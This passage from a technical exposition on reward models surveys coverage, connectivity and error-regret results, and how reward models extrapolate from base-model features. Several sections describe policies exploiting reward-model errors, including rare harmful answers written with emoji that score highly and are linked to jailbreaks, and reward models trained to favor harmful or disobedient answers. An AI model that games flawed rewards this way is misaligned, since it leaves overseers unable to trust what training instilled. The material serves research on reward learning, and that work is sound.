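A candidate that is wrong only about the offset between poems and programs makes no error on the comparisons, so the coefficient is infinite if the policy writes a larger share of programs than the baseline does. If both write the same share, the offset cancels out of the numerator and does no harm. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) bounds the coefficient by the square root of the largest density ratio when the two responses in each pair are independent draws and the baseline produced one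 of them. A ratio of 100 gives a coefficient of at most 10. Nobody can compute this coefficient exactly either, because it contains the true reward.

### Which differences the raters judged

For a linear reward, a developer can compute coverage from the features alone. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the covariance matrix of the feature differences,

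Σ = average of z zᵀ over the comparisons,

where z is the difference in features between the two responses. The coverage of a new pair with difference z is then √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z), and again lower is better. The error in the pair's predicted gap is at most this number times a term that shrinks like √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons.

Suppose the dataset from the flattery example grows to 1,000 pairs. In 500 of them only correctness differs, in 499 correctness and length differ together, and in one only flattery differs. The new pairs below then have these coverage values:

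| New pair differs in | Difference z | Coverage √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | (1, 0, 0) | 1.4 |
| Length | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Flattery | (0, 0, 1) | 31.6 |
| Correctness, with flattery on the other side | (1, 0, −1) | 31.7 |

The covariance shows that the error bound is more than 20 times as large for flattery as for correctness, whereas the previous section's test would show only that all four gaps are now identifiable. To measure a policy's coverage, Zhu and colleagues replace z with the policy's average features minus a reference vector. They need the reference vector because the reward's zero point is arbitrary, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

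Zhu and colleagues also show how thin coverage of one direction can affect a policy. In their example, four actions have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Raters compare the first two actions n − 1 times, and the second and third only once. Given the actions' features, this single comparison is the only evidence on whether the first two actions are better or worse than the last two.

The second action is 1 point worse than the third, but a Bradley–Terry rater prefers it 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted reward ranks one of the first two actions highest, and the policy loses at least 1 point compared with the fourth action. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 no matter how large n gets. Pessimistic estimators, which optimize a lower estimate where the data are sparse, avoid this loss because they only need the data to cover a good policy.

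If each response has its own feature, Σ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, with each line weighted by its share of the comparisons. The Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂ (the Fiedler value), is 0 if the graph is in several pieces and small if only a few comparisons connect the pieces. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the expected total squared error of the d scores is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n).

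If raters compare every pair among ten poems and ten programs equally often, λ₂ is 0.105. If only 1% of the comparisons are between a poem and a program, λ₂ falls to 0.002, and the bound requires about 53 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

Testing on held-out comparisons from the same distribution would barely reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues prove that the error on pairs drawn like the training pairs shrinks with d/n, regardless of the graph's shape. In the lopsided design, 99% of the held-out pairs would also lie within one group, where the unreliable offset between groups has no effect.

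### The connectivity degree

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this idea to any kind of reward model. Let H be the set of reward functions that the model can represent, and let Q be the distribution of prompts and responses it will score. For two functions f and g in H, write Δf and Δg for the gaps they assign to a pair. The connectivity degree is

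λ_conn = the smallest value, over all f and g in H, of (average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / Var_Q(f − g).

Strictly, it is the infimum, the limit that these values approach from above. The denominator is the variance of f − g over the responses that Q produces for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Minimizing the ratio means finding two reward functions that nearly agree on every pair the raters saw but disagree as much as possible on the responses to be scored. If the comparisons leave a gap on the target undetermined, λ_conn is 0.

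One of the two functions can be the fitted reward and the other the true one. By the definition, the mean squared error of the gaps on the target is at most 2/λ_conn times the mean squared error on the compared pairs. (The 2 appears because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.)

For m responses with separate scores and a uniform Q, the connectivity degree is m times the Fiedler value. In the example with poems and programs, it is 2.1 for the balanced design and 0.04 for the lopsided one. If the mean squared error on the compared pairs is 0.01, the error on the target is at most 0.0095 in the balanced design but can reach 0.5 in the lopsided one. It reaches 0.5 if the model is wrong by 1 point about the offset between poems and programs and right about everything else.

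For a linear reward, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2),

where Σ_P is the covariance of the compared feature differences and Σ_Q is the covariance of the features in the target, centered for each prompt. This eigenvalue picks out the direction in which the comparisons vary least relative to the target. In the 1,000 pairs above, the average squared difference in flattery is 0.001. If half of the responses to each prompt will be flattering, the variance of flattery in the target is 0.25, so λ_conn is at most 0.004. If no response in the target is flattering, the flattery weight cannot affect any ranking and drops out of the calculation.

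For neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues search for f and g by gradient descent. The search may miss the worst pair, so the estimate can be too high. In their synthetic tests, repeated estimates varied by at most about 10% over the middle of the range, but by 96% at one extreme, where connectivity was already very low.

A larger set of reward functions can only lower the minimum. A developer can therefore compute λ_conn for a linear model first. If the value is poor, it will be no better for a richer class that includes the linear functions. A good value for the linear model does not guarantee a good value for a full network.

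### From connectivity to accuracy

The scores put a pair in the right order if the error in the gap is smaller than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues call this gap the margin. Choose any threshold k. The model can misorder a pair only if the true gap is below k or the error is at least k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of at least k is at most the mean squared error divided by k². This leads to their accuracy bound:

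accuracy on Q ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · Comp / (k² λ_conn),

for whichever k makes the right side largest. D is a constant. Comp is larger for more flexible models and smaller for larger datasets. The bound holds with high probability, provided that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward is in H.

Suppose 95% of pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5, 85% a gap of at least 1, and 50% a gap of at least 2. If the mean squared error on the target is at most 0.1, the best threshold is k = 1, which guarantees at least 85% − 10% = 75% accuracy. Halving the connectivity doubles the error bound to 0.2 and lowers the guarantee to 65%. At a tenth of the original connectivity the guarantee is 25%, which is useless because guessing achieves 50%.

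Pukdee and colleagues tested both parts of the bound on synthetic data with 16 items and a known reward. Spreading the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially with few comparisons. To vary the connectivity, they changed how often high- and low-scoring items appeared as the losing response. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when the losers were close to a uniform sample. It fell to 0.03 when the losers were almost always very bad items, and to 0.006 when they were almost always very good ones.

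Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy in this experiment, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the minimum in the definition of connectivity. A low value means that the comparisons would fail to pin down at least one reward function in the class, which may or may not be the true one. In a further experiment, they chose the losing responses to maximize connectivity, which improved accuracy only when the true gaps were large.

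### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then computed connectivity for four public preference datasets. They took 10,000 pairs from each and fitted a linear reward to features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model whose parameters they left unchanged. They tested all four rewards on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. A stronger reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, not with people.

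| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, also produced the least accurate rewards. Both emphasize safety, which is a small part of what UltraFeedback tests. Ranking the datasets by margin would give a different order, because SHP has the smallest margin but is still about 4 percentage points more accurate than both safety datasets. UltraFeedback has the best accuracy, with lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin.

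The evidence is thin, with only four datasets and one test. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, although the 0.8-point accuracy difference is close to the noise between random seeds. The margins in the table are also gaps in the fitted reward, whereas the theorem uses gaps in the true reward, which nobody observes.

The absolute values are also hard to interpret. The version of connectivity used here equals 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs reach only 0.0009 on its test pairs. This is probably because the features have thousands of directions, and a few of them hardly vary in a finite sample. So connectivity is more useful for choosing between datasets of the same size, with the same features, than for deciding whether one dataset is good enough.

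### Why low average error is not enough

Connectivity and accuracy are both averages over a target distribution chosen in advance, but optimization moves the policy away from that distribution. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) examines when a low average error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy after this shift. The paper uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where error is low but regret is high.

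Their definition of a safe data distribution involves a distribution D over states and actions, an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L. They divide the regret by the difference between the best and the worst policy, so 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. D is safe if every policy has a regret below L whenever it is optimal for some reward model R̂ that satisfies

average over D of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / (range of R) ≤ ε.

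R is the true reward, and its range is its largest value minus its smallest. D is unsafe if even one reward model with a low error leads to a bad policy. The definition uses the error of individual scores, but Fluri and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for common training objectives, including those based on preferences.

If D gives every state and action some positive probability, then for any regret limit above 0 there is an ε small enough to make D safe (Theorem 3.1). As ε shrinks, the learned reward must approach the true one everywhere, and eventually every policy that is optimal for the learned reward stays within the regret limit.

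Proposition 3.2 shows how small ε has to be. D is safe if

ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest probability in D) · L,

where J is a policy's average return and γ is the discount factor. The returns can span at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of the rewards, so the factors in front of the smallest probability multiply to at most 1/√2. Suppose the rarest behavior has a probability of one in a million and the developer tolerates a regret of 0.1. The permitted error is then at most 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ / √2, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that no better analysis could raise this limit by more than a factor of √2.

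No preference dataset comes near such precision. If rewards span 10 points, the average error would have to be below 7 × 10⁻⁷ points. In the first section's example, 10,000 judgments of a single pair left a standard error of about 0.02, and reducing it to that level would take about 8 trillion judgments. A language model's rarest response also has a probability below one in a million, so the required error would be even smaller.

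In practice, a developer has a fixed error ε and needs to know which data distributions are safe at that level. A distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a total probability below ε under D (Proposition 3.3). This is because a reward model could give the maximum reward to everything this policy does and be correct everywhere else. Its error would be at most the full range of the reward, on less than a fraction ε of the data, so its average error would be below ε. The bad policy would get the maximum learned reward at every step, so it would be optimal under the learned reward.

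Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model is trained on many refusals and many harmful answers in ordinary prose. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space hardly ever occur in the data, so the reward model can score them highly with almost no increase in training error. If the policy produces such answers during training, the high reward will reinforce them. They suggest that such gaps may help explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

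Adding emoji answers to the data would close that gap, but under some conditions no choice of data is sufficient. Every data distribution is unsafe if at least 1/ε policies each have a regret of at least L and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state (Corollary 3.4). With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough, which for the chatbot could be a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer. The policies' shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of 0.01 or less, and a reward model can overrate everything that policy does without exceeding the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues argue that the corollary's condition is not especially rare.

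The corollary is consistent with Theorem 3.1, which lets the developer choose ε after seeing the data. An error well below 0.01 might make some distribution safe when there are a hundred styles, but with a million styles the error would have to be below one in a million.

For tasks without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also prove that a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a particular set of linear inequalities (Theorem 3.5). But the coefficients depend on the true reward and on which policies are bad, so this test works only in toy problems where both are already known.

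### The KL penalty does not remove the problem

Penalizing departures from the reference policy should make rare behavior harder to reach. With this penalty, a small enough error guarantees a policy better than the reference policy, provided that D gives everything positive probability and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included (Theorem 4.1). But the required error can again be too small to achieve in practice.

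Theorem 4.2 gives the corresponding negative result. If a deterministic policy has the worst possible regret, D is unsafe when it gives that policy's behavior a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where the constant C depends on the task, the penalty and the regret limit. The reward model now has to overrate the bad behavior enough to outweigh the penalty, so the behavior must be rarer in the data for the average error to stay low. For example, if C were 99 and the error ε were 0.01, D would be unsafe if the behavior made up 0.01% of the data or less.

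Fluri and colleagues prove a separate result for the standard language model procedure, which uses Bradley–Terry comparisons of responses from the reference policy and a KL penalty toward that policy. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, a reward model can predict the raters' choices almost perfectly on average and the policy that maximizes the penalized reward can still have high regret (Theorem 6.1). They expect real language models to meet this condition because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

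This happens because the penalized policy weights each response by e^(r/β) times its reference probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and every ordinary response has a true and learned reward of 0. One terrible response has a true reward of −3 and a reference probability of one in a billion, but the reward model scores it at 2.1. Its weight is 10⁻⁹ × e²¹, or about 1.3, while all other responses have a total weight of about 1. The optimized policy therefore gives the terrible response 57% of the time, even though the reward model's average error is only about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

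Making the response rarer does not help much. The score required to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion to its probability. At a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸, a score of about 4.2 has the same effect, and the average error falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These results concern every reward model with a low error, including ones that no training run would produce. A network that has learned to penalize harmful answers in English, French and unpunctuated prose might well penalize them in emoji too. If so, the counterexamples are mathematically possible, but training would not produce them.

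Fluri and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they expect the same of reward learning. They say it "remains to be determined" how far the failures they analyze account for the errors seen in practice. They defend the worst-case definition as the only tractable assumption, since it treats training and optimization as black boxes. They offer the results as "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses, where they think some minimal safety guarantee is necessary.

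They also present the language model result as evidence that the details of a real procedure do not remove the problem. That answers only part of the objection, because the theorem includes the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL penalty but allows any reward model with low error and does not describe how a network generalizes.

However, a few accidental overestimates among an immense number of rare, bad responses may be enough to cause the failure, even if the network does not behave like an adversary. Whether a trained network makes such overestimates depends on how it extends its scores from common responses to rare ones, and its average error on the comparisons is almost no guide to that.

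## Identify what decides the reward where there are no comparisons

When the comparisons don't determine a behavior's score, the score depends on the reward model's initial weights, how training changes them, and the features of the pretrained language model it is built on.

### A linear head on frozen features

Suppose a developer keeps the pretrained language model fixed and trains only the last layer, the reward head. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, its representation, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = w · h. For a comparison with winner y and loser y′, write z = h(y) − h(y′). The loss is −log σ(w · z), and its gradient with respect to w is

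−(1 − σ(w · z)) · z.

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so it adds a positive multiple of z to w. After any number of steps, w equals its starting value plus a combination of the feature differences in the dataset. If the two items in every pair match on some feature, every z has a 0 in that position and the feature's weight never changes. In the three-feature example, the model would reward or punish flattery according to the initial value of its weight.

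Regularization changes this by pulling all weights toward 0. Each step then multiplies an untouched weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the pull. Eventually the model ignores flattery, which is also a guess about what raters want. The shrinkage can be very slow. With η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, a thousand steps reduce the weight by 0.01%. (Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, also leave an untouched weight alone. But they can move combinations of weights that plain gradient descent would not.)

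The same argument applies to features that always vary together. In the earlier case, every pair differs by (1, 1, 0), so the comparisons determine only the sum of the correctness and length weights, which is 3. Gradient descent starting from zero can reach only multiples of (1, 1, 0), so it ends at (1.5, 1.5, 0) and scores a short correct answer the same as a long wrong one. If length is recorded in half-units instead, the same pairs, with the same judgments, differ by (1, 2, 0). The weights then end at (0.6, 1.2, 0), and length accounts for 2.4 of the 3 points. The model now predicts that raters will choose the long wrong answer over the short correct one 86% of the time.

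In a language model, pretraining sets the scale of each feature. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this scale matters in full reward models. The size of the update from one pair is at most a constant times the prediction error, 1 − σ(w · z), times the distance between the two representations. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those further apart produced larger updates. On RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, the reasoning pairs lay closest together and produced the weakest updates. A correct program and one with a fatal bug can have almost identical representations, whereas those of a refusal and a harmful answer lie far apart. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance improved results on the reasoning pairs by more than 5%.

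For a response that nobody compared, one training step on a pair changes the score by

η · (1 − σ(w · z)) · (h_new · z),

where h_new is the new response's representation. The score rises if h_new aligns better with the winner than with the loser, and stays put if h_new is at right angles to z. With frozen features, extrapolation therefore follows the language model's idea of similarity, which may or may not match the raters'.

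### Training the whole network

Developers usually train all the layers, so the features change too. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this for a two-layer linear network with a squared loss. Training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs, and they keep their pretrained values in all other directions. The head adapts to the changed features but applies the same weights to the unchanged ones.

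For example, suppose a pretrained feature measures correctness in English and French on the same scale, and a correct answer in either language deserves 3 points more than a wrong one. Raters compare only English answers. If the feature is frozen, the head learns a weight of 3, and correct French answers also get their 3 points. If the head starts at 0 and trains together with the feature in small steps, the English part of the feature grows from 1 to about 1.9, while the head's weight reaches about 1.6. Their product is 3, so English answers get the right score. The French part of the feature is still 1, so a correct French answer gets only about 1.6 points.

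Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers with ten benchmarks. Training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat full training by 1% on familiar data and 10% on shifted data, because the features change less when the head is already good. Full training did better than training only the head when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

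Some evidence suggests that this carries over to reward models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares ordinary training with ANCHOR, a method that preserves more of the pretrained representation. The researchers froze the representations from both methods, fitted the same kind of linear head to each using HelpSteer3 preferences, and tested the heads on two other datasets. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher with ANCHOR on one dataset and 0.9 points higher on the other. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further by freezing the language model and updating only the head while the policy trains. Its stated reasons are similar findings on robustness and the smaller amount of compute needed.

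In a deep network, however, unrelated topics can share features, so narrow training can change scores far from the training data. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained a strong Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, labeling the harmful answer as better in every pair. Before this training, the model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs, which covered eight kinds of advice. Afterwards, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of the pairs from the seven other areas, including law, careers and home safety. When the training pairs covered financial advice instead, the figure was 97%. Training could also change the head, but it barely did, so the change in scores came from the representations.

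The effect was weaker on questions further from advice-giving. On open-ended questions, the medically trained model scored the harmful answer higher 17% of the time, with 21% for a question about making a quick buck and none for one about historical figures. In a control run, the researchers used only sound medical answers and labeled the politer one as better. The model then scored harmful advice higher in only 10% of the test pairs, but the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones fell from 37 points to 3. Even harmless training on one topic therefore shrank the score gaps on others. Deliberately reversed labels are an extreme case, but what a model learns from correct medical labels presumably also carries over to legal questions.

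### What a single score per response adds

Giving each response a single number is an assumption, and it fills in many missing comparisons. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) work out how much this assumption helps in a toy problem. There are K responses to one prompt, and raters judge each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs n times. The true probability of preferring response i to response j is ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ, where rᵢ is the reward of response i and the rewards sum to 0. This formula is a linear stand-in for Bradley–Terry.

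An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair's probability from that pair's n judgments alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, its largest error over all pairs is at most

√(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n)).

A reward model can instead estimate rᵢ from all K − 1 pairs that contain response i. It adds up how far the response's share of wins exceeds one half in each of them, and divides by K. The corresponding bound is

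√(2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²)).

With 100 responses, 100 judgments per pair and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.25 for the unrestricted model and 0.04 for the reward model. The advantage grows roughly with √K. These are only upper limits on the error, but the reason for the difference is general. A judgment about i and j also helps the reward model estimate how i compares with every other response, while the unrestricted model has no data on a pair that raters skipped.

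The assumption causes errors when preferences are cyclic. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair. More data would not reduce this 20-percentage-point error, whereas the unrestricted model would learn all three preferences.

### A reward head or the policy's own probabilities

Developers can also get a reward model without adding a head. They take the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and solve it for the reward:

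r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward model, as opposed to an explicit one with a reward head. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but that the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average, and up to 7%, on data from other sources.

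In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that an implicit reward model need not learn to generate good responses in order to recognize them. This counts against one suggested cause of its poor performance, that it has the harder job because it must learn to do both. An implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in 10³⁰ attempts, then with δ = 1 and β = 0.1 the trained policy may still need more than 10²⁵ attempts to find one.

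They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The task is to find a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit model never generated a valid route, but it told valid routes from invalid ones on new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend on the particular tokens in a response. The argument is clearest when the features are frozen and each response is one token long. A language model has a separate row of output weights for every token in its vocabulary, and a comparison changes only the rows of the two tokens in it. Like the flattery weight, the rows of tokens that appear in no comparison don't change. The difference between the implicit rewards of any two such tokens therefore stays at its starting value of 0, and accuracy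 on these pairs stays at 50% however good the representations are (Theorem 2). An explicit model uses the same head for all tokens, so it can rank unseen ones correctly if their representations are arranged helpfully.

With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, so rewarding a response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

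To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and labeled the ones that agree as better. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

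They then trained both types on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and updating all the weights. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, "reworded" in the table means paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and "new domain" means math and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, "reworded" means a different set of math problems, and "new domain" means general chat and code.

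| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The rewording results support the explanation, and the gap on familiar chat data fits it, since new responses from the same source use different words for similar content. But explicit models also lost almost 9 points when the chat responses were reworded, so a reward head reduces the dependence on wording without removing it. Implicit models were 10 points better at moving from chat to math and code, which the theory does not explain. Lin and colleagues had tested mostly on other chat and summarization data, which may be why they saw the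 explicit model win so consistently. The evidence favors a reward head for a policy that will drift toward new phrasings of familiar answers, but not for one that will move to a new subject.

### Values inherited from the base model

If the language model's features guide extrapolation, two reward models with different base models should disagree where the comparisons provide little information. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found such a disagreement about values. They examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used each model's rewards to rank possible answers to 54 short questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method is a simplified form of the exhaustive token search described in the next section.

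The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, as it should if the models differ in values and not just in vocabulary. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models also put more weight on authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models on care, loyalty and sanctity.

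The same split appears in the language models before any reward training. Llama gives agency words a higher probability than Gemma does, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues also treated the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a word, weighted by how likely the models are to use it, as an implicit reward. This reward ranked "Freedom" above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

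To test whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than the whole summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, favored communion even more strongly, and their gap with the Llama models persisted at the largest amount of data. A gap also remained between published Llama and Gemma models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method is designed to preserve the language model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

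These experiments show that the choice of base model can matter even when the comparisons are the same. They cover only one-word answers and a few dimensions of value, so they do not show how much the inherited difference affects the reward for an ordinary paragraph. Questions about the greatest thing ever are probably rare in preference datasets, so the comparisons affect the rewards for their answers only through shared features.

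### When the defaults help and when they mislead

An inherited default goes from useful to harmful when new behavior separates features that went together in the comparisons.

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, an early study of language model rewards, shows both cases. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets and trained reward models based on the language model LLaMA-30B. In some pairs, the two sets were simply very different. A model trained to judge Python programs reached 84% accuracy on US history questions, and one trained on easy visual puzzles did moderately well on much harder ones. This suggested that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows the instructions.

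Other test sets separated instruction-following from features that usually accompany it. In one, the responder was offered $100 for disobeying, and the reward model favored blatantly disobedient answers. It also favored accurate answers when the instructions were to give inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common misconceptions.

Clymer and colleagues compared these errors with a rule that uses no preference data and picks the response the pretrained model finds more probable. The reward model agreed with this rule more often (70% of test examples) than it was correct (66%). They suggest that features common in pretraining data stand out more to the network, though they say their evidence for this is weak. The later results on Llama and Gemma fit that suggestion, since there too the rewards followed the base model's probabilities. Another possible reason is that probable responses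 were usually better in training, so the reward model may have learned to use probability as a cue. In that case, it should have copied the rule's mistakes most where the rule had worked best in training, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2).

Larger models did better on the very different test sets, but not on the test sets that separated features. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the simple rule. Methods that read the reward from the network's existing representations did somewhat better than ordinary training on the 15 hardest pairs, but even the best method was close to or below chance on six of them.

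For each planned use, a developer can therefore check which features the raters' choices confounded and whether the new behavior will separate them. Training two reward models on the same comparisons but from different base models can reveal some of the defaults, because the scores will differ where the base models do. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both base models probably learned from much of the same internet text, and a misconception common in that text can raise the score of the same wrong answer in both reward models.

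## Test the reward model on behavior no rater judged

Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some comparisons during training and counting how often the model gives the winner the higher score. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they have the same gaps. In the flattery example, no held-out pair would differ in flattery, so flattery weights of 0, 2 and 4 would all give the same accuracy.

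Rare behavior is almost as hard to check this way. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pairs, of which ten involve flattery, and the model orders 75% of all pairs correctly. Getting all ten wrong lowers its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while drawing another test set of the same size would typically change it by about 0.4 points. A policy optimized against this model could still flatter the user in every response.

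The tests below score other behavior instead. They start with those that need no new judgments and end with training a new policy.

### Score every response in a small space

A developer can score every possible one-token response with a reward model, though not every possible paragraph. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each token in the model's vocabulary as a response, about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

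Even two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one based on Gemma put "LOVE" and "felicity" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one based on Llama put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Part of this difference comes from values inherited from the base models, which the previous section covered.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used about 7,500 items from Wikipedia that visitors to a website had ranked through 1.8 million pairwise choices. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. The average between a model and the website's visitors was 0.29, or roughly 65% of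 pairs. This second figure is hard to interpret because the visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures. We can interpret the agreement between models without a human standard, since two models that order a pair differently can't both be right.

The prompt's wording also affected the scores. Replacing "greatest" with "best" changed little. Replacing "greatest" with "worst" should roughly reverse the ranking, but many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect of word frequency remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst".

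The reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below almost every other token in its vocabulary. In the Wikipedia items, the website's visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appeared mostly in unsafe or rejected responses during training. If so, the comparisons contained too few neutral or positive uses to separate the groups from the abuse directed at them.

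Longer responses require a search. The researchers adapted an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, using the model's gradient to choose candidates. The Gemma-based model gave the single token "LOVE" a score of 4.6, but it gave the same word 9.0 when placed between the asterisks that mark bold type. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap would mean raters choose the bold version 99% of the time.

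The exhaustive search covers its whole space, but that space is tiny. An absurd score for a one-word answer shows that the model extrapolates badly there, though a policy may never give that answer. A sensible ranking of one-word answers to one prompt is little evidence that the model scores paragraphs well. The same method is more informative in a control task with few states, because a developer can list the learned reward of every state and action.

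### Change what should not matter

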